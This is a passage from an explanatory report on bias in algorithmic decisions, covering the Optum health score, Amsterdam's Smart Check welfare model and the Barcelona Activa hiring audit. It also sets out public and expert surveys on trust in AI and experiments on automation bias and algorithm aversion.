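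In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company to either show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it (Fox 5 New York, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). UnitedHealth defended the product (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019).

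### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Optum's developers did not set out to test for racial bias in need, but Amsterdam's welfare model failed even though the city did almost everything that guides to responsible AI recommend. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the case by three news organisations, based on city documents and interviews.

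Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

The developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city carried out impact assessments and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public list of government algorithms known as the Algorithm Register, the city promised that an employee would check every flag and that staff would be trained to guard against automation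 bias.

Welfare recipients and their advocates on the city's Participation Council persuaded the developers to drop some variables. In March 2022 they still asked the city to stop the project, arguing that checking every applicant by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model that show how much depended on the choice:

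| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly over the population.

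Wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group is a reasonable aim, but it does not protect innocent people equally. The figures imply that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each whole group, it would flag 28 per cent of the innocent Dutch applicants and 37 per cent of the innocent non-Dutch applicants.

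In the first test, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

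The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and they did the reverse for applicants who had not. In their tests of the new model, the gap by nationality had almost vanished. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and non-parents had grown, but the city had not tested for that.

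The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, running from April to July according to the city's register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved to be flagged. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

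The model probably flagged too many applicants because the city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have solved this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones.

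Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate for women would be 12.2 per cent, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the women's rate would be 36.6 per cent, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

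In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted to test for about another year, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

After stopping the model, the city returned the work to caseworkers whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so bias remained in the process. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Its register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff. The entry gives the results of the early tests and the dates of the pilot but omits the pilot's outcome.

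### An employment agency from vacancy to shortlist

Smart Check was one model used at one step, but in many organisations software and people handle different steps, and a disparity can come from any of them. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Analysts there search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, look through the profiles it returns and send employers a shortlist. The audit used about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

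Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal once Galdón-Clavell separated the types of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate as share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 79% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 83% |
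| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 76% |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 103% |

There was no significant gap in jobs paying less than €15,000. The disadvantage was therefore concentrated in full-time and better-paid work, and it was larger for women aged 46 to 55 than for younger women.

Galdón-Clavell presents this as overall equality hiding disparities, as in the pooled pymetrics figures. The parallel is imperfect because the overall figure is for hiring and the others are for shortlisting. The hiring figure may also be incomplete, since the agency does not systematically learn what employers do with a shortlist.

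The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. People that age may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out (TalentClue allows searches by age and sex), or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate roughly halved over that period, which would shrink the gap even if nothing else changed. But if there were about as many women as men each year, the women's rate also rose from roughly 70 to 87 per cent of the men's. Audits in 2017 and 2022 would have produced quite different findings about the same agency.

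The audit could not show who or what caused the gaps. The agency kept no record of the search terms its analysts used or of the profiles that TalentClue left out, and the vendor did not disclose how it ranked candidates. The data also did not include candidates' qualifications and work experience, which might explain some of the differences. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose whom to match. But analysts may have searched for experience or availability that candidates had entered.

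### Why outcome data are scarce

A matched-pair test would have found little in most of these cases. The pymetrics games had no name to change, and Smart Check did not use nationality. Researchers found the health score's bias only when they compared the score with patients' actual illnesses. Controlled tests are still better at showing what caused a difference, as the Barcelona audit illustrates, but the tester has to know which detail to vary.

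Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test is a partial exception, because it used real applications and found the bias before the model had affected anyone. But a similar test of the corrected model gave reassuring results, and the new bias emerged only once the model was used for real decisions.

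Researchers seldom get access to outcome data from systems in use. Vendors treat their models as trade secrets, and many organisations never record the group membership or later outcomes that an analysis would need. Privacy law can also prevent access. Amsterdam could not legally give journalists its records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data before sending back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. This protected the applicants, but it required trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

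The pymetrics researchers had better terms. The company could review their paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings. But their access ended in December 2025 and they may not share the data, so anyone who wants to check the results needs a new agreement with the company. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from volunteering. They recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

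## Surveys: how the public and officials judge algorithmic results

Most people who apply for a job or a loan will never see outcome data on the model that scores them, so they have to judge it on general impressions. Pollsters have measured these impressions in some detail, mainly in the United States.

### The public and AI experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially useful because Pew put the same questions to both groups. In August 2024 it asked 5,410 American adults to compare today's AI with people who do a task for a living, and to say for each of eight tasks whether AI would do better, worse or about the same. Between August and October it also asked 1,013 experts, who lived in the United States and had presented or published work at one of 21 AI conferences. These are the percentages for four of the tasks,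 leaving out those who answered "about the same":

| Task | Public: AI better | Public: AI worse | Public: not sure | Experts: AI better | Experts: AI worse | Experts: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a hiring decision | 11 | 51 | 22 | 19 | 55 | 8 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 10 | 49 | 29 | 20 | 48 | 16 |
| Deciding who gets a loan | 19 | 39 | 23 | 41 | 31 | 10 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 26 | 33 | 26 | 41 | 31 | 9 |

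Few Americans think AI is a better judge than a person. The experts were much more favourable about AI for loans and diagnoses, but about half also thought it would do worse than people at hiring and parole decisions. In both groups, 55 per cent were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions. This concern doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of AI, since 76 per cent of the experts expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so they represent only the experts who replied.

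YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens in March and April how much they trusted AI. Forty-seven per cent trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 32 per cent trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions. Twelve per cent thought AI was better than professionals at choosing job candidates, and 50 per cent thought it was worse. Forty-seven per cent thought it was better at translating languages.

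People are more willing to let AI help with a decision than make it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about decisions on parole, jobs, loans, college places and who gets a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision unsupervised. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, would not allow it any role, while 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring. The survey used an online sample that was not randomly selected, so its figures are less certain than Pew's.

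This scepticism predates ChatGPT. In a 2018 Pew survey, 57 per cent of Americans called it unacceptable to screen CVs by algorithm, and 56 per cent objected to algorithmic risk scores for parole (reported in Becker's Hospital Review, *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*).

There is less evidence from other countries. The Global Recruiter's *Less than one in four people think AI to screen and select* (2026) takes its title from a British survey finding, but ThriveMap, the company behind the survey, sells hiring assessments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an earlier review that found that data on perceived algorithmic fairness came almost exclusively from Western democracies.

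Respondents may also have the wrong technology in mind. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 Americans in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots, 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, and only 1 per cent mentioned work or jobs. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is biased may be thinking of ChatGPT and have no opinion about the scores that courts use.

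### Recruiters, managers and officials

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 American recruiters, held between September and December 2025. The recruiters believed that they had the final say over whom to hire, and some saw AI as more objective than human judgment. But they used AI to define job qualifications, write interview criteria and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter could therefore make every decision herself while relying on descriptions that software had written. The study included only people who already used generative AI in hiring, and most of those contacted did not take part, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

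O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, which sells CV-writing software. Of those managers, 51 per cent were confident that employers use AI fairly in layoffs and 23 per cent had doubts. Yet 65 per cent said that AI automatically rejects some applicants before a person sees them.

Organisations can also adopt a model without thinking it especially accurate. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2026) combined interviews and group discussions in German companies with a survey of 410 people. The study found that companies adopted AI in personnel work mainly to save time and money. In the American interviews, many recruiters said they felt they had to use it, partly because senior managers told them to.

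There is little evidence on how legislators and civil servants judge algorithmic results. At least one 2026 poll surveyed federal policymakers and their senior staff about their own use of AI, but using a chatbot to prepare for a meeting is weak evidence that someone trusts a fraud score. Pew's expert sample included some people who worked in government, but too few for Pew to report their answers separately. Official statements are a poor substitute for a survey, because an official who defends a system in public may privately doubt it. There is therefore not enough evidence to claim that policymakers in general overrate algorithms.

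### Misreading an accuracy figure

Officials and managers often have to judge a model from a single figure, such as "95 per cent accurate", which can be true and still mislead them. Suppose a benefits agency screens 10,000 claimants, 1 per cent of whom have committed fraud. Its model has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning it flags 95 per cent of those who committed fraud, and a specificity of 95 per cent, meaning it clears 95 per cent of those who did not.

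| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16 per cent. An investigator who thinks a flagged claimant is 95 per cent likely to be guilty has confused sensitivity with positive predictive value, which also depends on the base rate *p*:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

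If 20 per cent of claimants had committed fraud, 83 per cent of the same model's flags would be correct. With a base rate of 1 per cent, its specificity would have to rise to about 99 per cent for half of its flags to be correct. At that base rate, a program that flagged nobody would have an overall accuracy of 99 per cent, compared with the model's 95 per cent.

An average can also hide large differences between cases. If a hiring model makes mistakes on 2 per cent of 900 ordinary applications and 32 per cent of 100 unusual ones, it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 and is 95 per cent accurate overall. Its accuracy on the unusual applications is 68 per cent, which may be the relevant figure for someone who changed careers at forty.

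A tool can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes for each. ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS was right for 64 per cent of black defendants and 67 per cent of white defendants, despite the large gap in false positive rates. The same score can also correspond to different levels of risk in different groups. Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) cites validation studies of two criminal-justice tools in which women were less likely to be rearrested than men with the same score.

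Finally, "accurate" usually means that the model agrees with the recorded labels, which may be wrong. The benefits agency in the earlier example detected only 240 of 400 frauds, so a model that reproduced its records perfectly would be rated 100 per cent accurate but miss 40 per cent of the frauds.

The Pew and YouGov questions don't include an accuracy figure, so the answers can't show how often people make these mistakes. The Rutgers survey tested general knowledge of AI by asking people whether 12 statements were accurate. The average score was 48 per cent, about what people would get by guessing if they had to choose one answer or the other. Daily users scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

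### Why people might trust a number

One explanation for trust in algorithms is that machines seem neutral, since a program has no personal ties to applicants and doesn't get tired. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring*, based on a survey from December 2022, found that about half of Americans thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants consistently. More expected it to be worse than better at spotting some workers' potential. These answers are compatible with the low trust in later polls, because a program can be consistent and still judge badly, for example by taking points off every CV containing the word "women's". The Gender Equity Policy Institute argues that presenting outputs as objective makes bias harder to detect. That is plausible, but a poll about AI in general can't show whether calling something a score makes people less suspicious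 of it.

People may also trust numbers whoever or whatever produces them. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 60 per cent of American adults said they believe information is factual when it is based on data. Fewer said so of information verified by scientists (49 per cent) or an academic institution (39 per cent). This is the most direct survey evidence for the explanation, though the question was about information in general. A risk score is a forecast, and basing it on data doesn't make it a fact. The hospital score that understated black patients' needs was based on a great deal of data, but it predicted spending, not illness. Kalff and Simbeck cite research suggesting that personnel departments use metrics partly because senior managers prefer to talk in terms of data.

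A third possibility is that people follow scores because doing so protects them from blame. An official who releases a defendant against a high score will have to explain herself if he commits a crime, whereas one who follows the score can point to it. These surveys offer almost no evidence of how strongly this incentive affects anyone, and people have good reason not to admit to an interviewer that it does. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed emphasised their own authority, which is hard to combine with blaming the software, but recruiters would be expected to say this anyway.

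### The task and the result

Differences in the task explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes research in which people judged algorithmic and human decisions about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They associated algorithms with efficiency and objectivity, and valued human managers for their authority and the recognition they could give. Polls about parole or hiring get more hostile answers, perhaps because people think these decisions require understanding the individual.

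Even proof that AI is more accurate might not persuade most people to rely on it alone. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 asked who should evaluate medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate. Only 3 per cent chose AI alone, while 81 per cent wanted both AI and a human doctor. This preference may be reasonable, since a doctor might catch some of AI's remaining mistakes and can answer a patient's questions.

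People's judgments of fairness also depend on whether they got the result they wanted. *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which an AI avatar interviewed 220 people in Britain, Germany and the United States for a job. Most trusted the avatar, but trust fell among those who did not get the job. To the researchers' surprise, people who resembled the avatar in skin colour or gender were more likely to feel unfairly treated. Having a stake in the result may affect people's judgments even before there is one. HRTech Edge reports an American Staffing Association survey in which 43 per cent of people considering a new job thought AI recruiting tools were more biased than humans, compared with 29 per cent of people with no immediate plans to change jobs.

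*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) attributes people's judgments of fairness to mental shortcuts and incomplete ideas of how a system works. As a result, a system that meets a formal definition of fairness can seem unfair. A system that fails the definition can also seem fair, which is more worrying for oversight because people who benefit from a biased model have little reason to question it.

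ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in rulings that went against them and made them less inclined to appeal. Fewer appeals are an improvement only if the rulings were right. If an explanation persuaded people to accept a mistaken ruling, it would remove one of the few ways of discovering the mistake.

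### Why stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour

In Pew's 2024 survey, 63 per cent of Americans said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them. By February 2026, 49 per cent used chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users sometimes asked them for medical advice. A patient can ask for advice and still make her own decision, but if she doesn't check the advice, she comes closer to letting AI decide for her. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 58 per cent, apparently of daily users, had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere.

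Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Among Americans who don't use them, 45 per cent told Pew Research Center that not trusting them to be accurate was a major reason, though more people cited lack of interest or concern about their personal information. Doubts seem to have less effect once people start using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about the technology. Some have little choice, since 31 per cent of employed adults said their job requires them to use it.

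A general opinion of AI also differs from a judgment about one case. A caseworker may tell a pollster that AI is often biased, and then have ten minutes to decide about a claimant with a high fraud score. To reject the score, she needs a reason to think it is wrong about this claimant. Her general distrust doesn't give her one, and looking for one takes longer than accepting the score. Researchers have to observe people in her position to measure how often they follow the advice.

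People who distrust algorithmic results may still be unable to challenge them, because without disclosure they may not know that a model has scored them. In the Rutgers survey, 76 per cent of respondents wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants.

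## Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

Researchers measure how far people follow algorithmic advice, whatever they think of AI in general, by randomly assigning different advice to similar cases and comparing people's decisions.

### Shortlisting with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 Americans who shortlisted candidates online for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two black, Asian or Hispanic. Their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth was unqualified, which disguised the purpose of the study and showed which participants weren't paying attention.

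Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers made up the recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, they recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

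They discarded scenarios in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, and others in which an error had produced the wrong mix of recommendations. This left 1,526. Anyone who chooses three of four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority:

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
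|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices without advice did not differ significantly from their choices with balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched it almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they resisted it only slightly. Seven of the eight shifts from the no-advice choices were statistically significant.

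A participant who "favoured" white candidates still chose one of the two others, so the 90 per cent figure implies that white candidates were selected 95 per cent of the time and the others 55 per cent, not that nine in ten places went to white men. The lower rate is 58 per cent of the higher one, well below the 80 per cent needed to pass the four-fifths test. The ratio under moderate bias, 71 per cent, would also fail.

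The participants had little reason to resist the advice. The four candidates were equally good, so following it didn't lower the quality of the shortlist, and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a worse candidate on a model's advice. The bias was also hard to see. A fair assistant picking two of the four at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time, so one severely biased shortlist looks quite ordinary. In the University of Washington's summary of the study, Wilson says that people accepted the bias "unless bias is obvious". A recruiter might notice it after fifty shortlists, but each participant saw only one that was severely biased.

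Participants who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them were only partly protected from bias. Their choices moved by only 4 per cent on average when severe bias matched the common stereotype, with white men recommended for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, but by 49 per cent when it ran against the stereotype. They may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and missed the other.

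About half the participants took an implicit association test before they saw any CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures linked to racial groups and to high or low status, and faster sorting suggests a stronger association. Among those who took it first, preference for black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13 per cent higher, and preference for Asian candidates in low-status jobs was about 13 per cent lower.

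The University of Washington reports this as a 13 per cent drop in bias, which overstates the result. The order of the tasks changed the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The result also concerns stereotypes about jobs and does not show that people followed biased advice less. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices, so if the test had an effect, it may have come from making people think about race.

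### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with people who hire or lend for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict both results.

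1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. A third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

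The warning had no measurable effect. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they rated both models equally fair and accurate.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary for the public, reports that people were "just as likely to follow" either kind of advice. It omits the low rate given in the full report, so a reader could easily conclude that people usually followed the advice. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest difference possible, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have produced 50 per cent. The same result would occur if participants followed the advice in a tenth of choices and tossed a coin for the rest.

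Ignoring the advice led to worse results. The applicants whom the human-resources professionals chose with the generic model's help had solved 60 sums on average, compared with 65 for those it recommended. Bankers got back 110 tokens but could have got 120 by following the advice. These figures probably overstate the models' performance, because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants rather than testing them on new ones. But the professionals' choices without advice were no better than random, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

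The advice had only a weak influence, but it still changed whom participants chose. With the generic model, professionals chose Italian applicants less often. The fair model didn't have this effect, but it left German professionals' preference for German applicants in place. Participants favoured women when they had no advice, and the fair model reduced that preference.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), the conference paper on the experiment, concludes that the generic model turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. But the detailed results in the later report describe such a reversal only among male professionals. Overall, they show that the generic model reduced the preference for women, as the fair model did.

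The two experiments seem to contradict each other, since the Americans followed severely biased advice about 90 per cent of the time and the Europeans barely followed theirs. Several differences could explain this. The Europeans were professionals, they had money at stake, and their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave the Europeans other grounds for choosing. They also saw a grade for each characteristic and had read which factors the model used. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time across the two designs, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

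### Relying too much and relying too little

The conference paper describes its result as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, define algorithm aversion as rejecting an algorithm's recommendation in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. They argue that this can do as much harm as automation bias, and give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

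How often people agree with a model doesn't show whether they are accepting its wrong answers or rejecting its right ones. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80 cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, and so agrees with the model 80 per cent of the time. A careless reviewer who accepts 80 answers at random also agrees 80 per cent of the time, but on average she accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. That leaves her correct in only 68 cases, compared with 80 if she had accepted everything.

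In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of mistake separately. They had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each one right or wrong. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew every correct answer.

Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click. This small amount of extra work made the first group reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took other characteristics into account. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistake people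 made more than the number, which matters when one kind is worse. An agency that makes its staff write a justification for overruling a fraud score can expect them to overrule fewer scores, including wrong ones.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who liked AI more missed more errors and were less accurate overall, while sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures. This seems to conflict with the European experiment, in which people who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it. One difference is that Beck and colleagues asked about general attitudes beforehand, whereas participants in the European experiment described their own behaviour afterwards, which people often do badly. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may not have caused the better performance.

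The type of error affected detection more than anything the researchers varied between participants. People caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Reviewers are good at finding mistakes they can check against the page. Nothing in an applicant's file contradicts a score that is ten points too low because of a biased label, so reviewers cannot find that error the same way.

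### Visible errors and welcome advice

The best-known finding on algorithm aversion, cited by Beck and colleagues, is that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed humans overall (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015). For example, if a model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and a person in 30, someone who stops using the model after its first error and decides alone will make ten more mistakes per hundred cases.

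Beck and colleagues tried to produce an effect similar to Dietvorst's in their own experiment. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the remaining seven. The result doesn't refute Dietvorst, because a mistake can only put people off if they notice it.

A very good record can also lead people to rely on a tool too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. This is partly because checking an accurate tool rarely finds an error. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred cases and each check takes two minutes, a reviewer works for more than three hours, on average, to find one error.

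People may also be more likely to accept advice that agrees with what they already think. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that officials dealing directly with the public trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. This may be sensible if their judgment is good, but it can also turn fair advice into an unfair outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 claimants from each of two groups, and half the flags in each group are wrong. If an inspector dismisses 40 flags in the group she trusts and 10 in the group she suspects, she investigates 60 people from the first group and 90 from the second.

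The European experiment only partly supports this idea. The conference paper concludes that professionals overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic model more often when its advice matched them. People who had said they preferred women or Italians did choose them more often, but the link was about equally strong whether they received fair advice, discriminatory advice or none, so the models don't seem to have changed people's preferences. The full report also contradicts itself on nationality, stating in one passage that the generic model influenced Italian professionals more and in another that it influenced Germans more.

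### Experts, students and crowd workers

Much of the disagreement over automation bias may come from differences in who takes part in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments with AI that explains its advice. It lists nine studies that found automation bias, though one appears twice, and four that found none. Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. These workers judged questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend, in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and all four studies that found none were of this type.

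Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people paid by the task have little reason to examine advice carefully. This is plausible, but the comparison covers about a dozen studies, and their tasks also differed in difficulty. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than describing the present. In the American hiring experiment, participants with more hiring experience were influenced as much as the others, though probably few of them were professional recruiters.

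Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to rely too much or too little on the algorithm.

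West Point teaches its students about AI and about decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the result. They acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selected them, and they might also differ from civilians in how seriously they take a question about targets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. An experiment that gave the same training to some cadets but not others would be more informative.

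Both experts and lay people faced much lower stakes in these experiments than they would at work. No applicant lost a job because of a choice in the American study, and Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 for the whole task. The tasks were also short, with the European professionals making 12 choices and the cadets typically finishing in 12 minutes. Someone who uses the same tool for a year might grow careless, or might learn where it goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues invented the advice they gave, as did Beck and colleagues. This gave them exact control over its errors, but participants never used a real product. These limits don't all bias the results in the same direction, so the rates at which participants followed advice can't simply be adjusted up or down to predict what judges and recruiters do.

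### Explanations

Having the model explain itself, so that the reviewer can see when its reasons are bad, has had mixed results as a remedy for over-reliance. Ziadeh and Knoche describe experiments with model cards, short documents that list a model's training data and known biases. The cards reduced automation bias in some experiments and showed no effect in others. The European professionals saw how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade and still chose no better than people without advice.

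Explanations can also make advice more persuasive without making it easier to judge. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people accepted advice more readily when it was explained but were no more accurate.

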